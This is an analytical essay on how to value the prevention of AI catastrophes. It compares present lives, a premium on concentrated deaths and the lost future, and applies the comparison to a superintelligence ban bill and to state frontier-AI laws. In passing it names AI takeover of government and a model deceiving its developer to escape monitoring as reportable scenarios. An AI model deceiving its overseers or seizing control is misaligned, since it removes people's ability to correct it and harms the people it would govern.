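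It isn't clear that the horror is catastrophe aversion, either. Rheinberger and Treich discuss Posner's figure as a case in which people might pay extra because widespread deaths horrify them. But someone might be just as horrified if everyone became sterile and nobody died early, and that person would be reacting to the end of humanity. The extra $20 million per person is a premium for concentration only if it is added because the deaths happen together.

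Most of the 12 billion people Posner counted had not been born when he wrote in 2004, but he left out everyone who would be born after 2100. Rheinberger and Treich note that others think the figure is much too small, and they cite Bostrom. At $8 million each, 10¹⁶ future lives would be worth 80 million quadrillion dollars, a sum so large that it hardly matters whether Posner allowed for horror.

Of these claims, Posner's comes closest to relying on catastrophe aversion, though it depends on it for only part of a number. Sunstein's proposal to give catastrophic losses extra weight would provide a more explicit premium, but he was writing about environmental risks.

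### A bill about control as well as deaths

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the second criterion also covers humanity's destruction.

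The sponsors gave several reasons. Casar warned of a risk to "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which also states that AI could help to create bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. The headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) included a warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes Sanders calling AI "an existential threat to humanity".

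Sanders's complaint about "the future of humanity" is that a few technology companies are deciding it when people throughout the world should be. He would have the same complaint if the companies were certain to keep everyone alive, so it differs from the lost-future argument despite the similar wording. The case for the bill therefore loses little if we leave out the unborn generations, and nothing if we give no extra weight to deaths that happen all at once.

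Removing the deaths from the argument weakens the case for the ban more, but part of it still holds. An AI that took over the government without killing anyone would meet the bill's definition. The people living under it would lose their freedom. A count of deaths would not include that loss, but it would harm them rather than later generations. Someone who valued self-government highly could therefore support the ban even if they expected no deaths.

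The permanent ban is harder to defend than the pause. If superintelligence could greatly lengthen people's lives, as Bostrom supposes in his 2026 calculation, someone who counts only present lives has a reason to delay it until it is safer, but not to give it up forever. The lost-future argument also supports delay more than a permanent ban, because superintelligence might help humanity survive longer or live better. A supporter of the permanent ban has to think that the danger will never fall far enough, that the benefits are doubtful, or that people should not hand over control whatever they get in return.

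The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill would ban any AI with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Since the sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, the magazine's writer argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. Anyone defending the ban on those systems would have to show how much it reduces the chance of a later disaster, and none of the three reasons helps show this.

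### Spending much more, or putting extinction first

One modest conclusion about AI is that governments should spend much more than they do on reducing extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley, and also Jones, reach it by counting the benefits to Americans alive today. Someone who cared only about future generations could reach it too, so it would still hold if either reason were rejected.

Many longtermists go further. According to *High risk, low reward*, Bostrom and Ord believe that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on poverty, inequality, global health or racial injustice. Their reason is that it could preserve humanity's whole future.

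The table shows how much these conclusions differ for a donor who could save two million people by spending $10 billion on malaria nets. It gives the reduction in the chance of extinction that the same money would have to achieve through work on AI to do as much good.

| What the donor counts | Weight of an extinction, in separate deaths | Reduction needed to match the nets |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 4,000 |
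| People alive today and the next ten generations | 88 billion | 1 in 44,000 |
| People alive today, with a premium at γ = 1.2 | 765 billion | 1 in 380,000 |
| People alive today and 10¹⁶ future lives | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 5 billion |

Small reductions in extinction risk are worth little to a donor who counts only living people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million saves 80 living people on average, which bed nets could do for $400,000. On Bostrom's figures, the same reduction is worth 100 million lives. Claims that almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs other good causes therefore depend on counting future lives, and on there being very many of them.

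The table also shows when catastrophe aversion would change a donor's choice. If $10 billion lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a donor with γ = 1.2 would choose AI, and a donor who counted each death equally would choose nets. A writer could defend AI spending on this basis without mentioning future generations, but would have to persuade the second donor to accept an exponent that few survey respondents seem to share.

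The strong claim can succeed even if the future is worth less than 10¹⁶ times as much as one life. In the symposium, MacAskill described a society that fills the solar system with happy people for five billion years. He then imagined exchanging it for a gamble with a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a similar society 20 times the size. The gamble doubles the expected number of happy lives, but he found taking it problematic. Perhaps, then, the value of a future levels off as it gets larger. He thought this would weaken the case for longtermism a little but not defeat it. For instance, if the whole future could never be worth more than 1,000 times the lives of everyone now alive, the reduction in extinction risk needed to match the nets would still be only 1 in 4 million.

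Even people who accept all this may not have reason to put extinction first. The symposium's question was whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill used his trillion-dollar figure to argue for more work on improving those futures. He expects funding for extinction prevention to grow as the dangers become clearer, because present people have strong reasons of their own to prevent it. He expects hardly anyone to pay for work such as ensuring that people make good use of resources beyond the solar system. On this view, the strength of the present-lives argument gives longtermists a reason to spend their own money on work other than preventing extinction.

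Andreas Mogensen replied that extinction is permanent, while later generations may undo whatever people achieve now by improving values and institutions. MacAskill agreed that permanence mattered but thought that some institutions could become permanent too, perhaps because AI enforced them. He thought this was a good deal more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's first instinct was that extinction was at least as likely, but neither had a calculation to settle the question.

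The participants also had to decide whose extinction mattered. The question concerned all intelligent life that began on Earth, so if an AI killed everyone and went on to flourish, that might not count as extinction. One commenter put the chance of extinction in this sense at well below 1 percent this century, because some AI would probably survive. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at around 90 percent without a global ban, because he thought the surviving AI would not matter morally. Someone who counts the deaths of living people does not need to settle this dispute, since eight billion people would die either way.

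### When critics reject longtermism

Some critics of AI extinction risk make the opposite mistake from advocates who conflate the reasons. They notice that prominent advocates are longtermists and, because they themselves reject longtermism, treat the danger as if there were no other reason to take it seriously.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write that "AI doomsayers" often appeal to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. They object that talk of annihilation makes biased algorithms and lost privacy look trivial, and that fairness requires attention to the here and now. They want an ethics that ensures "people living now can lead minimally good lives". But an AI catastrophe would kill people living now, so even without future generations, the case for preventing extinction rests on a concern that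 Jecker and colleagues already share.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of algorithms, makes a more careful argument in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. It takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter, but it objects to the calculation in which even a 1 percent chance of affecting virtually infinite generations outweighs anything that happens only in the present. This fairly describes how the lost-future argument can outweigh every other concern. But even counting only people alive today, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which wouldn't outweigh every other concern but which no government would ignore.

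Other objections in the paper apply regardless of whose interests count. AlgorithmWatch points out that probabilities of AI extinction are personal judgments about something without precedent, unlike the observed frequencies of coin flips. If the 1 percent estimate is worthless, so is the figure of 80 million expected deaths calculated from it. The group also suggests that human rights violations might erode democracy until societies could no longer cooperate against existential threats. Someone who accepted this would protect human rights partly to prevent extinction.

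Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians towards future problems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

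Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT's success explains both the funding and the fear. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. Even if the argument is right, it concerns the effects of talking about extinction, so it applies equally to someone who talks only about the eight billion people alive today.

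The critics' best reply is to grant that extinction would be terrible for living people and ask what that implies about priorities. Advocates want scarce money and talent to go to AI risk instead of other causes, and the table shows how much easier that is to justify with 10¹⁶ future lives than with eight billion present ones. If advocates can't show that the money would reduce the risk enough, they can justify choosing AI over malaria nets only by appealing to the lost future or defending a premium on avoiding catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch therefore has a point when it objects to frameworks that treat existential risks as "categorically more important than present harms", because counting present lives doesn't give AI risk that status.

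The strength of this reply depends on the sums involved. AlgorithmWatch reports that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The same money spent on bed nets would have saved about 67,000 people. To save as many living people on average, the research would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 119,000. If the chance was originally 10 percent, the research would have to remove less than a ten-thousandth of that risk. If it was 0.1 percent, the research would have to remove nearly a hundredth, and an advocate who doubted that it had done so much would need to appeal to future generations again.

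## What follows for AI disasters that kill many people but not everyone

Most arguments about AI risk concern extinction, but the first AI risk laws cover disasters that kill or seriously hurt as few as 51 people. The lost-future argument gives little direct reason to single out a disaster from which humanity recovers. If nobody can defend giving deaths extra weight when they happen together either, an AI disaster that kills millions may seem to deserve no special attention.

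### One disaster and ten thousand scattered deaths

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an AI disaster that kills 10 million people but leaves humanity able to recover, which comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose AI systems also contribute to 10,000 deaths a year that happen one at a time, through wrong diagnoses, faulty vehicles and similar failures. A planner who gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together considers the disaster risk and the separate deaths equally bad, and would pay the same to eliminate either.

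At γ = 1.2, 10 million deaths in one disaster count as much as about 251 million separate deaths, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of the disaster counts for 251,000. If the planner treats each scattered death as a separate event, 10,000 scattered deaths count for 10,000, and the disaster risk is 25 times as bad. But economists usually apply the formula to the total deaths in each possible outcome. Ten thousand scattered deaths in a year then count for about 63,000, and the disaster risk is four times as bad. At 0.84, the exponent from Rheinberger's road-accident study, the disaster risk is less bad than the scattered deaths either way.

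The table gives the badness of the disaster as a multiple of the badness of the scattered deaths.

| What the planner counts together | γ = 0.84 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the same event | 0.08 | 1 | 25 |
| Deaths from the risk in the same year | 0.33 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Deaths from the risk in the same decade | 0.48 | 1 | 2.5 |
| All deaths in the world in the same year | 0.99 | 1 | 1.02 |

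The disaster is the same in every row. In the first row, the multiple is the death toll raised to the power γ − 1, regardless of the disaster's probability. In the second row, the multiple is 1/p raised to the power γ − 1, where p is the disaster's yearly probability, and it doesn't depend on the death toll. At γ = 1.2, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths would also be four times as bad as ten scattered deaths, the same expected number. In the last row, the planner adds the 62 million people who die every year anyway, and the premium nearly disappears.

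The multiple also depends on what counts as one event. If the disaster were a pandemic, an analyst could count it as one event or as 50 national outbreaks that each killed 200,000 people. Counting it as 50 outbreaks would lower the multiple in the first row from 25 to about 11.

This sensitivity was one of the earlier objections to a premium. A planner with γ = 1 avoids it because they get the same answer in every row.

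### What a planner without a premium still counts

Ten thousand expected deaths a year justify a lot of public spending. If the disaster struck people everywhere equally, about 410 of those deaths would be American. If preventing each death is worth $10 million, the US government should be willing to pay $4.1 billion a year to eliminate the risk. That is more than 40 times what Shulman and Thornley thought the whole world was spending to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. A donor would be harder to persuade, since malaria nets could save 10,000 people for about $50 million.

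Shulman and Thornley left disasters of this size out of their calculation. They point out that this undervalues their package, because the same measures would also prevent many smaller catastrophes. They also think countries should share the cost. A $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would, on their cautious figures, be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could find it worthwhile.

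The 1-in-1,000 chance is only an illustration. Stefánsson observes that we can't use Keeney's definition to determine whether the risks from AI are catastrophic, because nobody knows their precise probabilities. Calculating expected deaths also requires those probabilities.

The forecasts that Shulman and Thornley collected also sort disasters by what kills people, not by whether AI contributed. Metaculus forecasters gave a 33 percent chance that the human population will fall by at least a tenth within a period of five years or less before 2100, and a 23 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if it did. Multiplying the two gives a 7.6 percent chance of such a fall from an engineered pathogen. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about a 1 in 950 chance each year of at least 800 million deaths, or more than 840,000 expected deaths a year. If AI were responsible for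 1.2 percent of this risk, its share would match the 10,000 expected deaths in the example.

Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 10 percent for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people before 2100, and 2 percent for one that causes extinction. They answered long before modern AI existed, and people who attend such a conference may worry more than most. The Metaculus forecasts can't be checked for decades. Both sets of figures suggest that informed people consider very deadly disasters several times more likely than extinction, but neither measures how much AI adds to either risk.

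A planner without a premium can also count harms other than deaths. The estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion assumed about 625,000 deaths. At $7 million each, those deaths account for $4.4 trillion, so the total loss was about 3.7 times the value of the lives. If the AI disaster caused as much illness and economic disruption relative to its death toll, it would be 3.7 times as bad as 10,000 scattered deaths that caused neither. A planner who weighed events separately would need a γ of about 1.08 to get the same result from a premium.

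The comparison somewhat overstates how much worse the disaster is, because faulty vehicles and wrong diagnoses also injure people and cost money. Disruption also doesn't closely track the number of deaths. An attack on computer networks might kill few people and still halt supply chains around the world. Ten million deaths spread evenly over the planet would kill one person in 800, whereas the same number in a country of 20 million would kill half the population, and the state might fail. The γ formula gives both cases the same premium, but an analyst who estimates the disruption directly can distinguish between them.

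Bereavement, by contrast, gives little reason to rank a disaster that kills 10,000 people above 10,000 separate deaths. The separate deaths leave about as many mourners, and perhaps more, because a disaster can kill whole families and so leave fewer relatives to mourn.

### How a survivable disaster could cost the future

A disaster that killed 10 million people could still destroy humanity's future indirectly. Survivors might fail to rebuild, or they might rebuild but face a higher risk of extinction later, perhaps because rival countries blamed each other and rushed to build more dangerous weapons. The disaster might also leave lasting values and institutions worse, for example if governments took emergency powers and never gave them up. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that raises existential risk in such ways, and Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war. They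 add that a war might damage the character of the societies that go on to shape the future.

Let q be the amount by which the disaster, if it happens, raises the probability that humanity permanently loses its future. If that future holds 10¹⁶ lives, the expected loss is q × 10¹⁶ lives. This is greater than the 10 million deaths when

> q > 10⁷ / 10¹⁶ = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. The bar is higher if the expected future is shorter, as it is when Thorstad assumes that the risk of extinction stays high.

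| Expected future | Lives | q at which the lost future outweighs 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One billion people at a time, 20% extinction risk in every century | 5 billion | 1 in 500 |
| The next ten generations | 80 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| One billion people at a time, 0.1% extinction risk in every century | 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sagan's estimate | 500 trillion | 1 in 50 million |
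| Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 1 in a billion |

Judging by past disasters, humanity would probably recover from 10 million deaths, which is about how many people ordinarily die worldwide in two months. The Spanish flu killed roughly 3 to 6 percent of humanity, at least 20 times the share that 10 million deaths would be today, and civilization continued. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but no major society collapsed entirely. Farmland and buildings survived, labor became scarce, and wages rose in many regions.

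Survivors of a much worse disaster would inherit written records, domesticated crops and refined metal, which the first farmers lacked. But they would have fewer easily reached fossil fuels than the people who first industrialized, and most of them would be used to getting their food through long supply chains. Medieval villagers mostly grew their own food, so the Black Death is an imperfect guide to a modern collapse.

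But no historical record could show that q is less than one in a billion. Even a thousand comparable disasters that all ended in recovery would only be strong evidence that the rate of failure to recover is below about 3 in 1,000. Historians can also only study a past that humanity survived.

Judgments about larger disasters offer another starting point. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a hundred years at about 5 percent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 percent. Together these imply that one such war in 50 would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley assume that the war would kill at least five billion people, 500 times as many as the AI disaster. How far q falls between the two is a guess, and the guess decides the result:

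| If q falls with | q for the AI disaster | Expected loss of future lives (out of 10¹⁶), as a multiple of the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The number of deaths | 1 in 25,000 | 40,000 |
| The square of the number | 1 in 12.5 million | 80 |
| The cube of the number | 1 in 6 billion | 0.16 |

A disaster that left more than 99.8 percent of people alive seems much less likely to end civilization than the first row implies. Nobody has the evidence needed to choose between the other two rows. If the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent a century, the lost future is worth only 2 percent as much as the deaths, even with the first row's q.

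A disaster could also make extinction less likely, because 10 million deaths might frighten governments into controlling dangerous AI. If it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion, a planner who counted 10¹⁶ future lives would have to conclude that the disaster had been good on balance. The planner could add that there are far better ways to persuade governments. Still, many people will find it hard to trust a calculation in which 10 million deaths matter less than a change in extinction risk too small to detect.

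Scattered deaths might change the future too. AI systems that killed 10,000 people a year might also erode trust in hospitals and courts. If this raised the chance of a permanent loss by just one in a trillion each year, the expected loss to the future would outweigh those deaths. By the indirect route, then, the disaster is worse than the scattered deaths only if it is more likely to do permanent damage. That is plausible, since a sudden shock can topple governments, but it isn't true by definition.

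### Whether tiny probabilities should count

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the importance of the far future grows faster than people's influence over it fades. People may be able to make a good state of the world more likely in a hundred years but no more likely in a million. He reports that long-range forecasts tend to be less accurate than short-range ones, and that chaotic systems can turn small changes into large, unpredictable ones.

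He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if people simply maximize expected value and don't mind basing their choices on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But he also finds that on some plausible views about the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. Philosophers call them Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

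Fading influence is a more serious problem for the indirect route than for the argument about extinction, because extinction is permanent. After a disaster that people survive, every successful step of rebuilding removes some of the disaster's effect on later centuries, and q measures only the permanent part of that effect.

The chance of lasting safety suggested in *Extinction risk and longtermism* answers doubts about how long the future will be, but it doesn't increase q. The same writer thinks that a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everybody, but that if civilization collapsed, people might live on for a very long time until an asteroid or supervolcano killed them. This would be a permanent loss following a disaster that people survived, but a nuclear war could kill hundreds of times as many people as the AI disaster.

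A planner could ignore any probability below, say, one in a million, but must then choose which probability to compare with the cutoff. If q is 1 in 25,000, it is above the cutoff. The chance that the disaster happens this year and causes a permanent loss is only 1 in 25 million, which is below it. Over a century, that chance adds up to about 1 in 250,000, which is above it again. The cutoff has the same weakness as the premium, because the result depends on how the planner divides up the risk. A company could also split a large gamble into thousands of steps that each fell below the cutoff.

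Without a cutoff, the planner has to act on a number that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand. A reasonable compromise is to count the indirect route as a further reason to prevent disasters that could bring down governments or start wars, without trying to express that reason as a number of lives.

This difficulty doesn't arise for an AI takeover that killed few people but permanently deprived humanity of a worthwhile future, because q would be 1. A planner who counted only deaths would treat a takeover that killed a thousand people as one ten-thousandth as bad as the disaster that killed 10 million.

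### Laws that start at about fifty victims

California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 victims of a single incident. An earlier version set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people through a developer's model, and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The Senate's amended text lowers the threshold to more than 50 people and adopts California's single-incident wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

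Illinois followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the third of its kind and the first to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. Congress may replace all three. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws.

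In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the California legislature does not justify these thresholds by saying that deaths are worse when they happen together. Legislators wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also expected developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is what a planner would ask for if they gave no extra weight to deaths that happen together.

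The threshold doesn't work like a premium either. Fifty-one serious injuries qualify even if nobody dies, and so does expensive damage that hurts nobody. The definition also puts an incident with 51 victims in the same category as one with 10 million. Stefánsson explains that someone who maximizes expected value gives no special treatment to an outcome merely because it falls beyond a threshold. He adds that Martin Peterson proved that an aversion to catastrophes defined by a threshold violates principles even weaker than those of expected utility theory. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and a reporting rule has to have a threshold. Stefánsson's points would be a serious objection if the laws instead told governments how much to spend on saving each life.

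There are practical reasons to define a catastrophe as a single event. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and the Illinois law also relies on an emergency management agency. A single large incident can require more ambulances and hospital beds than a city has, while the same number of injuries spread over a year may not.

Another reason is that courts can make a company pay for small accidents, which gives it a motive to prevent them, but a company can't pay in full for a disaster that costs more than it owns. If each life is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths cost $500 million, which is also the yearly revenue above which California counts a developer as large. The 10 million deaths in the example would cost $100 trillion, far more than any company could pay. This is a good argument for regulating in advance against very large disasters, but it would put the line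 well above 50 deaths for the richest developers.

An incident can also be a warning of worse to come, and the laws' reporting rules reflect this by covering some incidents in which nobody dies. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Losing control of a model qualifies if even one person is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt, provided that the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

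The single-incident rule is hardest to defend for scattered deaths with a common cause. Suppose criminals use one model's expert help in a hundred separate chemical attacks that each kill 40 people. Four thousand people die, but no attack is large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If deaths deserve no extra weight for happening together, these deserve at least as much attention as 4,000 deaths in one attack. Reporting rules may be more useful for the scattered attacks, because everyone would notice a single attack that killed thousands, but a pattern across a hundred smaller ones may emerge only if someone collects the reports. Legislators could close the gap by also counting all the deaths a model contributes to in a year.

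California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify models capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and it allows them to set several tiers. Developers therefore don't need a new law to add tiers for disasters that might kill thousands or millions, or a separate one for smaller harms that recur. California has also told its Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the definitions to be reviewed don't include the 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk.

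### Which safeguards each reason favors

All three reasons support monitoring for new pathogens, developing vaccines and making powerful AI systems do what people intend. Each of these measures could save many living people, make the deadliest events less likely and protect the future. Disagreements arise over other measures.

| Safeguard | Present-lives argument | Premium for concentration | Lost-future argument |
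|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing AI flaws that kill people one at a time | As much support as its expected lives saved deserve | Less support than preventing a disaster with the same expected toll | Little support |
| Using different AI systems in different hospitals | Support only if fewer people die on average | Support even if the average stays the same | Little support |
| Preventing nuclear war | Strong support | Strong support | Weaker support than for preventing AI catastrophes |
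| Preventing an AI takeover that would kill few people | Little support | Little support | Very strong support |
| Refuges | Little support | Little support | Strong support |

Suppose that a thousand hospitals each use an AI system with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills ten patients. The expected toll is ten deaths a year whether the systems are all different or all the same, but if they are all the same, one flaw could make every system fail at once and kill 10,000 people. A planner who puts a premium on avoiding catastrophes would pay to keep the systems different even if this saved no lives on average. A neutral planner would pay only if it saved lives on average, which it might, since hospitals with working systems could take patients from those whose systems had failed.

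The present-lives and lost-future arguments support different priorities on nuclear war because, by Ord's estimates, a war that kills billions is about 50 times as likely as one that destroys humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a government with a fixed budget would move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics if it were guided by the lost-future argument. They note that this might be a mistake if a nuclear war's indirect effects on later risks are large.

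The three reasons differ most on the value of refuges, which are large, well-equipped shelters where some people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods" because they would save at most a small portion of the people alive today.

If a refuge would save 10,000 people from a disaster that would otherwise kill all eight billion, a planner who counts each death equally would value it as much as lowering the chance of the disaster by one part in 800,000. A premium hardly changes this. At γ = 1.2, the equivalent reduction is one part in about 670,000, because the formula gives each of the last 10,000 deaths only slightly more weight than the average death. But if the occupants had a one in ten chance of restoring humanity's whole future, someone who cared mainly about that future would value the refuge as much as lowering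 the chance of the disaster by a tenth. These estimates assume that the refuge works against the danger in question, and it would probably protect people better from a pandemic than from a hostile AI that could search for survivors.

Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a global catastrophe in a decade at 1.85 percent. At that rate, the refuge would save 185 people on average, even if all its occupants would otherwise have died. At $7 million per life, saving them is worth $1.3 billion. Shulman and Thornley imagine each American contributing $5 a year, which would raise $16.5 billion over the decade. A government that spent all of that on a refuge of this size would be spending more than nine-tenths of it for the sake of people who don't yet exist.
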